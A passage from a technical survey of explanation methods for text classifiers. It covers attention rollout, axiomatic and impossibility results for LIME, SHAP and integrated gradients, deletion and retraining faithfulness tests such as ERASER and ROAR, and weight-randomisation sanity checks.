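Here $A^{(\ell)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the copy of each vector that bypasses the attention step. Suppose that in the first of two layers "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, and that in the second layer each word attends only to itself. Rollout gives "not" a share of 0.4 in the final vector for "good", while the second layer's weights alone would indicate that "not" has no influence. Rollout corrects for some of the mixing, but it still uses only attention weights and ignores what the vectors contain and what the other layers do with them.

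Other recent work uses attention as one part of an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites findings that some heads in BERT follow particular grammatical relations or attend to a fixed distance from each word. These findings are evidence of what a head does across many texts, but they don't show that it mattered for a given prediction. Researchers would have to check that by intervening on the network's internal features. The paper also describes Grad-SAM, which sets negative gradients to zero and then multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. This is close to the combined ranking that Serrano and Smith found more informative than attention alone.

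Some researchers still defend attention on Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms. *There is More to Attention* (2025), on image transformers, repeats their distinction between "an" explanation and "the" explanation, and proposes filtering attention maps statistically instead of discarding them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) goes further, claiming that attention over the sentences of a legal case definitely provides some useful explanation. It tests this by removing the sentences with the highest attention and measuring how the predictions change. The test is sensible, but a change would show only that those sentences mattered. Serrano and Smith also found that removing the states with the highest attention usually had more effect than removing random ones, but they argued against attention because other rankings did better.

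## What can be proved about attribution scores

The experiments on attention compared rankings of words with one another, though nobody knew which ranking was right. A proof avoids this problem by starting from a definition of what a score should do, but its conclusion holds only for the models and questions its assumptions cover.

### Arguments from axioms

In this field, an axiom is a property that a method's scores must have for every model. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof for Shapley values uses a few axioms. The most important here is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus a reference value, such as the average prediction.

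Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with two other properties, sensitivity and implementation invariance, which *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* sets out. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. It also requires that a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input, even if they differ internally.

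Axioms can rule out attribution methods. The plain gradient violates sensitivity, because its score for $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ is zero. Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy all the properties above, but they divide the credit differently when a network outputs the smaller of two numbers. Another axiom can single out one of them, but this justifies the choice only if there is already a reason to want that axiom. Implementation invariance also has a drawback, because it excludes scores that depend on how a network computes its output, which is what some users want to know.

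A score that satisfies every axiom may still not measure what the user wants to know. Suppose a linear model predicts whether a reviewer is angry by counting the exclamation marks in the review and subtracting the number that this reviewer normally uses. The normal number is unrelated to anger, but subtracting it makes the count more informative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such a feature a suppressor variable and lists Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and LRP among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. The paper treats this as a defect, which it is if the user wants to know which features are associated with anger. But the model does use the normal number, so the sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for it.

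### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME samples its altered copies at random, so one can ask what its coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, answered this for tables of numbers and a black box that is itself linear, with weights $a_j$. For such data, LIME divides each feature's range into four boxes, and the surrogate only records whether a copy falls into the same box as the original. The limit that Garreau and von Luxburg derived is equivalent to

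$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the average value of feature $j$ among the copies in the original's box, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average among the others, with nearby copies counting more.

Because $a_j$ is a factor of the coefficient, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model ignores, as it should. But the bracket differs from feature to feature, which distorts the relative sizes of the coefficients. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, the coefficients were about 11.4 and -4.1. If the weight of $x_2$ were -20, its coefficient would still be only -8.2, and LIME would rank the less influential feature first.

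The bracket also depends on the kernel width. If the copies outside the box lie on both sides of it, their average can equal the average inside, which makes the coefficient zero. Garreau and von Luxburg made $x_2$ disappear from the explanation by changing the width from 1 to 0.53. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the original input generally has an error that more samples don't remove. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they extended the analysis to LIME's default settings and to more kinds of model. They found artifacts that can make the explanation misleading for models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

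On text, LIME does better. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied the default version without the step that selects a limited number of words. In a text with $d$ distinct words, and with a very wide kernel, the coefficient of word $j$ is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ present}]$$

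A word scores highly if the model's average output over the copies of the text that keep it is higher than the typical average for the other words.

If the model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of exactly 1 and all others 0. If the model checks whether several words are all present, those words get large positive coefficients and the rest get coefficients close to 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also tried a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words high scores, and "food" the highest. For a linear model on TF-IDF values (word counts adjusted for how rare each word is), LIME's coefficient for each word is about 1.36 times the word's weight in the model times its TF-IDF value.

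Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. In the "not good" classifier, the kernel width therefore affects only how LIME scores the interaction between the words. That effect can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of their examples, "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose a width.

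The convergence theorem is of little practical use at LIME's default width. The number of copies it requires grows with $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width, and at the default of 0.25 the exponential factor alone is about $10^{69}$. LIME uses 5,000 copies by default. The evidence that LIME behaves as predicted in ordinary use comes from Mardaoui and Garreau's simulations, in which 100 runs on each model agreed well with the predicted values. Those models are simple enough to understand without LIME, so although a failure on them would have been damning, the agreement is weak evidence about how LIME behaves on a recurrent network.

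### Models that share a score and behave differently

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model behaves near the input. An invented case with a single feature shows the difficulty. Three models predict the probability that a review is negative from its number of exclamation marks, and all five numbers are equally common:

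| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For a review with two exclamation marks, completeness requires the only feature to receive the whole difference. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2 in all three models. Integrated gradients with a baseline of no exclamation marks give 0.6 - 0.1 = +0.5 for any smooth curves through these points. Yet a third exclamation mark would raise the probability in model A, lower it in model B and leave it unchanged in model C.

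Any rule for reading these scores has to treat A and B alike. If the rule outputs "a third mark would raise the probability" with probability $q$, it is right about A with probability $q$ and about B with probability $1 - q$. These two probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if a coin toss decided the answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with many features, for every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of the individual models' scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models contains pairs like A and B, which differ near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the method's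 comparison inputs extend beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

This is a worst-case result, but the Shapley value and the slope can also differ in sign for simple functions. If $f(x) = x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly between -1 and 1, the Shapley value of $x$ is $x^2 - 1/3$ and the slope is $2x$. Their signs agree on exactly half of the range.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. In the example, a single run with three exclamation marks gives 0.8, 0.3 or 0.6, which answers the question. There seems to be little reason to prefer an attribution when one has a specific question. But this approach requires having the question first, and with the newsgroup classifier, the question came from using LIME.

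### A different approximation for each neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an account of why the methods disagree. They showed that eight of them find the linear function $g$ that best approximates the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\bigr]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, which defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ fits.

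| Method | Where the linear function has to fit | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Inputs extremely close to the original | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The original plus random noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The line from zero to the original | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with parts removed, mostly few | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Copies with parts removed, mostly very few or nearly all | Outputs |

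Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the largest error that the best linear function makes on any input. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error reaches at least $d$. For $x^2$ between -1 and 1, the best linear function is the constant 0.5, whose largest error is 0.5, at both ends and in the middle. The tangent at $x = 0.8$ is almost exact nearby, but at $x = -1$ it gives -2.24 where the true value is 1. The theorem holds because every linear function has an error of at least $d$ at some input, so its error reaches at least $d$ in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

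The best attribution method therefore depends on which changes to the input matter. Different methods may still give similar scores on well-behaved models. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows mathematically that, for smooth image models, LIME's score for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over that patch.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the model exactly when the model is linear. This is a sensible minimum, but it guarantees nothing about nonlinear models. They add that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME don't test the surrogate on perturbed copies of the input held back from the fit, so the surrogate may overfit to a small sample.

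### What an explanation adds to the prediction

An explanation that merely repeated the prediction would be perfectly faithful and useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, therefore measure how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ to which the model is known to belong. $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains the functions in this class that make the same prediction for the input, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

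$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on $n$ points.

By this definition, a gradient is not informative about a model known only to be differentiable, because any such function can be adjusted in a tiny region around the input to have the required slope without changing its output at any of the $n$ points. Gradients become informative if the slope has a known limit and can't change too fast. SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth when $n$ is large enough, but not about trees of unlimited depth. Anchors that hold for fewer than 100% of the cases they cover are also uninformative about trees of unlimited depth. This would include a rule that only just meets Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold of 95%.

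Günther and colleagues prove these results for tables of numbers, and not all of them carry over to text. The argument about gradients carries over fairly easily, because a text model only receives the vectors of real words. Its slope at the vector for "good" could therefore take any value without affecting its output for any other word. The proof about SHAP fails when the features are words that are either present or absent. It relies on two examples almost never sharing the exact value of a continuous measurement, whereas almost any two texts share the values of some word features.

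They conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. This is stronger than what they proved. A gradient still correctly gives the slope at one point, and by their own definitions it rules out some functions. The theorems do show that a user who wants to draw conclusions about other inputs needs extra information, such as a guaranteed radius within which the explanation hardly changes, and someone would have to verify that guarantee.

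### Several equally good models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concerns features that occur together. If "Ward" and "6" appear in exactly the same hospital letters, one training run may produce a model that relies on "Ward" and another a model that relies on "6", with identical predictions on the hospital's letters. A faithful ranking puts a different word first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A tie would be stable but not complete, because a complete ranking orders every pair of features ("complete" here does not mean that the scores add up). No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

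The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof, which confirms that the reasoning is valid but not that it is relevant to a particular case. Another training run would have given a different ranking, but this matters little to someone with one finished classifier, because the two models really do rely on different words. The difference does matter a great deal to someone who treats the ranking as a finding about hospital letters.

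### Possible models and trained ones

The LIME theorems cover models simpler than the ones people want explained, and the impossibility theorems cover classes that include far stranger models. None of these proofs shows where a trained text network lies between the two. Training might favour smooth functions, for which most methods work reasonably well, or it might produce something like models A and B.

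The hints come mostly from data other than text. Garreau and von Luxburg found that their formula for linear models also roughly predicted LIME's coefficients for a non-linear model of house prices. Günther and colleagues cite findings that the gradients of ordinary image networks are often noisy, while those of networks trained to withstand small changes to the image are often readable. These findings fit their theorem about slopes that can't change too fast.

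None of the theorems describes a reader, either. No proof guaranteed that LIME would help people choose the better newsgroup classifier, and it did.

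## Deleting words and watching the prediction

The most common way to test an attribution on a trained network is to delete the words with the highest scores and run the network again. If the network relied on those words, its prediction should change more than if other words were deleted. Serrano and Smith tested attention weights in much the same way. The procedure can also serve as an explanation by itself.

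### Erasure as an explanation

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored a word by how much worse a network did without it. Let $S(e)$ be $-\log P$ of the correct label for a text $e$, and $S_{\neg w}(e)$ the same quantity after deleting the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is the average relative increase over the set $E$ of test texts that contain it:

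$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S_{\neg w}(e) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, which doesn't fit the scores they report.)

On film reviews, the most accurate of the researchers' three recurrent networks had its highest scores for words like "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". "Greatest" scored 9.5 in that network and 0.7 in the simplest one. The researchers concluded that the better network focused more on words that express sentiment. But the score also depends on how confident the network was before the word was deleted. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 10.4, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 gives only 2.2, so part of the difference between the networks may be due to confidence.

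Negative scores were useful for finding errors. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", deleting "bonehead" made the correct, very positive label much more probable. The network had apparently treated the word as criticism of the film.

They also looked for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the predicted label. Trying every set would take too long, so they trained a second network to choose the deletions. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of deleted words if the label changed, and 0 otherwise. On hotel reviews, this network found phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service. For one of the two classifiers they tested, it had to delete more words and sometimes deleted passages about other aspects.

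### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned deletion into a standard test. Its benchmark has seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Three are the FEVER claims, MultiRC questions and film reviews that Glockner and colleagues used. The others contain reports of clinical trials, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and pairs of sentences (e-SNLI), where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The texts average from 16 tokens (words or parts of words) for the sentence pairs to 4,761 for the trial reports.

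Some of the measures compare a model's rationale with the human one. Suppose a person marked six words and the model selected five of them plus one other. The score is the overlap, five words, divided by the union, seven words, or 0.71. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match. For methods that score every word, they measure how highly the human-marked words rank. People don't fully agree with each other. On the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

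To measure faithfulness, they use two differences in probability. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the rationale alone leads to nearly the same prediction.

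A rationale that contained the entire text would have a perfect sufficiency of zero, so a comparison is only fair between rationales of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in each ranking and average the results. These are the averages for a BERT model with an LSTM on top:

| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
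|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| FEVER | Sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. Attention was hardly better than a random ranking on FEVER, and on e-SNLI its top words preserved the prediction less well than random words did. Yet attention agreed best with the human rationales in five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues report only agreement with human rationales for rationale extractors like the 2016 method, because they regard these models as faithful by construction.

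LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by deleting words. The result shows that LIME is good at predicting the effect of deletions, which is some evidence of faithfulness but not independent evidence. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that their measures are the best, and they call measuring faithfulness an open question.

Comprehensiveness can also penalise a correct explanation when a text contains the same evidence twice. Glockner and colleagues give an example from FEVER, where the claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence of the article says that she married four times, and the next describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended. If a model relied on the first sentence and the explanation selects it, deleting that sentence may barely change the probability, since the other is still there.

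### Texts with holes

A more fundamental objection is that a text with words missing is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls, the deleted words may have mattered, or the network may just handle broken sentences badly. If it stays high, that may be weak evidence of how the network handled the full sentence.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that deleting words can produce strange results. They repeatedly deleted one of the least important words, as measured by the gradient, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one reading-comprehension example, the model was given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When they had cut the question down to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with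 a confidence of 0.91.

This was typical, with the questions shrinking to an average of 2.3 words and the second sentence in a sentence-pair task to 1.5. People did much worse with the shortened text, and their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7. When Feng and colleagues showed people a shortened text next to one with random words deleted, they chose each roughly half the time.

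The ERASER formula gives "did" a sufficiency of 0.78 - 0.91 = -0.13, which is better than the full question's score of zero. The measure may still be sound, because Feng and colleagues left the paragraph intact, and the model may have been choosing a likely answer from it while making little use of the question. In another of their examples, the paragraph says where each of two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word of the question, and the model stayed just as confident without it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the gradient, which seems right, because an absurd explanation can be faithful if the model itself behaves absurdly.

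However, the model's behaviour on a fragment may be specific to that fragment. In a question about a free advertisement, deleting one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to training, which never taught the models to be uncertain about nonsense. They trained the models further to give uncertain predictions on the shortened texts. Afterwards, the paragraph questions could only be cut to 5.0 words on average, while accuracy on normal questions hardly changed (from 77.4% to 78.0%). This complicates deletion tests, because it shows that two models can do equally well on ordinary text but respond very differently to fragments.

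### Retraining, masking and replacing

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the network after the deletion, so that it learns from inputs with gaps. Working with images, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in each training and test picture with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered pictures, and measured its accuracy. If those pixels were important, accuracy should fall further than when random pixels are replaced.

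On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was 76.7% accurate. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the first drop therefore happened because the altered pictures were unfamiliar to the network, not because information was missing. With retraining, gradients and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three image collections. Averaging the gradients with SmoothGrad didn't help, but a variant that squares them before averaging did far better than random.

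Retraining has a serious drawback, however, because the new network may rely on different things from the old one. A faithful explanation of the invented hospital model highlights the "Ward 6" footer. If we delete all the footers and retrain, the new model can learn from "chest pain" instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the explanation fails the test even though it was faithful. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had seen something similar with the numbers in word vectors. Their networks relied heavily on one number in almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained, the networks came to rely on another, and after both were removed and the networks retrained again, performance was no worse.

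Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and tried to solve this problem. They replace the 10% of words with the highest importance scores with a mask token, retrain the network, calculate new scores with it, and repeat, masking another 10% each time. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which is still enough to predict the positive sentiment. A faithful method should give "liked" a high score in the next round.

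They summarise each result as a percentage. A score of 0 means that masking by importance did no more damage than masking at random, and 100 would mean that it immediately did as much damage as masking everything. The second network in the table, RoBERTa, is a transformer similar to BERT, and SNLI is a sentence-pair task:

| Task and network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
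|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | not tested | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | -10.7 | -13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |

On SNLI, integrated gradients were the worst method for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa. Attention did better than its reputation after 2019 suggests. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no single method can be recommended in general, and that the methods have to be tested for each model and task.

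But their procedure can't test a particular finished model, since it trains new ones. The masking can also reveal the correct label. If the method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" still visible indicates a positive review, and the retrained network can learn this. Madsen and colleagues say that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

Retraining tests may also reward the wrong property, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that they favour blurry attributions. This is plausibly because a model can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing patch. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the most successful methods they tested tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the deleted area may explain some of that success.

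A solution that needs less computation is to train the model on randomly masked text from the start. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this and then masks words in rounds, as Madsen and colleagues did, but without retraining. It also checks that each masked text still resembles the training data. This method can test one finished model, or even one prediction, but only if the model was trained this way, so it doesn't help with an ordinary classifier already in use.

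Another way to avoid the gaps is to replace the deleted words with others that fit, as Anchors does. The text reads naturally, but the new words have meanings of their own. Replacing "not" with "very" in "not good" makes the phrase strongly positive, while replacing it with "hardly" leaves it negative. The measured importance of "not" therefore depends on which replacements the program tends to choose. A program that chooses likely words may also put back the evidence that was removed, because the most likely words in a bad review are often negative.

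### When methods disagree

Every version of the deletion test has problems. An alternative is to check whether different methods give the same answer, but they mostly don't. *Order in the Court* found that in most cases none of the methods it compared agreed, and that agreement was especially low for a transformer and for tasks with pairs of texts. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also found disagreement on tabular data, including records of criminal defendants and loan applicants. It suggests that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, because each method is more likely to give a different false explanation of a complex model.

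Disagreement between methods doesn't by itself show that any explanation is false, because the methods may be measuring different things, as with the scores for "good" in "not good". But if two methods are both meant to find the single deletion that would change the output most, and they give different words, at least one is mistaken. Running the model a few times with different words deleted will show which.

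Agreement between methods doesn't prove much either, because two methods can share a weakness. The gradient and the gradient times the input do, for example, with $\min(x, 1)$. *Order in the Court* asks whether any method should be the standard for the others, and concludes that people should stop grading methods by agreement. Madsen and colleagues criticize comparisons between attention and gradients for the same reason.

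### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which researchers had rarely stated.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If it holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. By this standard, Wiegreffe and Pinter's second network is evidence against the faithfulness of attention, because it makes the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. But the assumption is doubtful, because the hospital models made the same predictions even though one relied on "Ward" and the other on "6".

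According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should therefore stay much the same when the input changes slightly and the output doesn't. By this standard, the sudden fall in the importance of "advertisement" in the example from Feng and colleagues would count as a failure. However, they suggest the model itself may be unstable in such cases, in which case a faithful explanation would have to change too. The assumption is also hard to apply to text, because a small edit such as adding "not" can greatly change the meaning.

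Deletion tests depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The phrase "not good" violates this assumption. Deleting "good" raises the probability of a positive review by 0.3 and deleting "not" raises it by 0.8, but deleting both raises it by only 0.4. Jacovi and Goldberg say the assumption has been justifiably criticized, and they don't endorse it.

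Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by human approval, and this applies to ERASER. Its measures of agreement with human rationales can only show plausibility, however carefully people marked the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that use correct labels supplied by people, because an explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency meet this requirement because they follow the predicted class whether or not it is right, while retraining tests fail it because they measure accuracy, which depends on the correct labels.

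Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to keep proving that methods are unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and there will always be some input for which the explanation misrepresents the model. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", and therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is. The results of Madsen and colleagues, which varied so much between networks, support this approach. But comprehensiveness is a poor scale for comparing faithfulness between models, because it also depends on how each model reacts to the gaps left by deleted words.

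More recent work has not produced an agreed scale. Brinner and Zarrieß's 2025 results for MaRC and Shapley values show the same split between plausibility and deletion scores as ERASER's results for attention and LIME. A revised version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that cites research from 2025 still describes the choice of measure as contentious. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the 2026 thesis, concludes that no single measure is sufficient for all tasks and applications, so it evaluates highlighted words on several properties. It also tests explanations that link words in pairs, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence, because separate scores for the two words can't show that the model compared them.

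## Tests in which the right answer is known

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the network relied on. Some researchers avoid this problem by using a model simple enough to read, or by planting a clue in the training data that the network is bound to learn. They then check whether the explanation matches what the model relied on.

### Models that people can read

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way in 2016. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 reviews of books or DVDs, and restricted the models to at most ten words per review. On another 400 reviews, they measured what share of the words a model used appeared in LIME's list of ten. LIME found over 90% of them for both kinds of model. A simpler method, which keeps removing the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees, because removing a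 single word often has no effect on a tree.

This was an easy test for LIME. A logistic regression adds up one weight per word and converts the total into a probability, so it is almost the same kind of model as LIME's surrogate. Decision trees aren't linear, but these used individual words as their features, as LIME's explanations do. A recurrent network may rely on word order or combinations of words, in which case there is no list of ten words to find. The test also measured only recall, so if a tree used four words, LIME could list those four with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%.

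### Documents stitched together

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) devised a test of explanation methods for deep networks. They shuffled the sentences of newsgroup posts, joined them ten at a time, and used a network to classify each resulting document. If the network assigned a document to "Middle East politics", the word that the explanation method scored highest should come from a post in that group. They discarded the 14 to 20% of documents that the network assigned to a group none of the sentences came from.

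Another test uses a grammatical task. A network reads "the link provided by the editor above" and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. The right answer depends on the subject, "link", so an explanation method should give that word the highest score.

They compared existing methods with their own variant of LIME, called LIMSSE, which runs the network on random passages of one to six consecutive words. The table gives the percentage of highest-scoring words that were in the right place. The CNN is a convolutional network, which processes short windows of text, and the results for verbs cover only correct predictions:

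| Method | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN | Verbs, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 25 | 79 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 59 | 89 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 60 | 89 | 78 |
| LRP | 79 | 89 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 83 | 89 | 67 |
| Random word | 22 | 21 | 27 |

On the CNN, most methods did equally well. On the LSTM, choosing words by the length of the gradient was hardly better at finding the right newsgroup than choosing them at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the length having no sign. LIMSSE was the best method for newsgroups, but for verbs it barely beat the rule of always choosing the last word before the verb (66%). A six-word passage often can't contain both a distant subject and the end of the sentence.

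The answers treated as correct in this test are only approximately correct. A positive review may contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb although it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues argue that such errors don't invalidate comparisons between methods, which seems fair when the differences are as large as these.

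Unlike comparison with human highlighting, the test also doesn't penalise a method for reporting a shortcut. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. In one post, LRP marked the name as evidence for electronics, but the person who highlighted the relevant words did not. In a stitched document, marking "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics would count as correct if the word came from an electronics post.

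### Randomising the weights

Researchers can also test an explanation without knowing what it should be, as long as they know it should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, working from the last layer back to the first. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map that stays the same can't have depended on that learning and is no use for finding errors in the network.

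The plain gradient changed when the weights were randomized, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heat maps even when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained network. They would have looked convincing, because the outline of a bird is a plausible reason for predicting a bird.

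After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the network's layers, the shape of the bird in the input image was still visible in the heat maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the signs of the scores had been scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture appears in the heat map whatever the network does.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures affects the result. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, in which case its heat map should resemble the trained network's. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network,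 but both photographs for an untrained one. The method also passed the test when the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the version of the test that randomises layers starting from the last.

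The results for images don't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews. The scores from integrated gradients soon bore almost no resemblance to the originals, with or without multiplying by the input. A word's vector has no visible outline that could appear on the heat map, and summing the scores for its entries lets positive and negative values cancel out.

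Integrated gradients therefore pass the test on text, but passing doesn't prove much, because a method that gave every word a random score would pass too.

### Planting a shortcut

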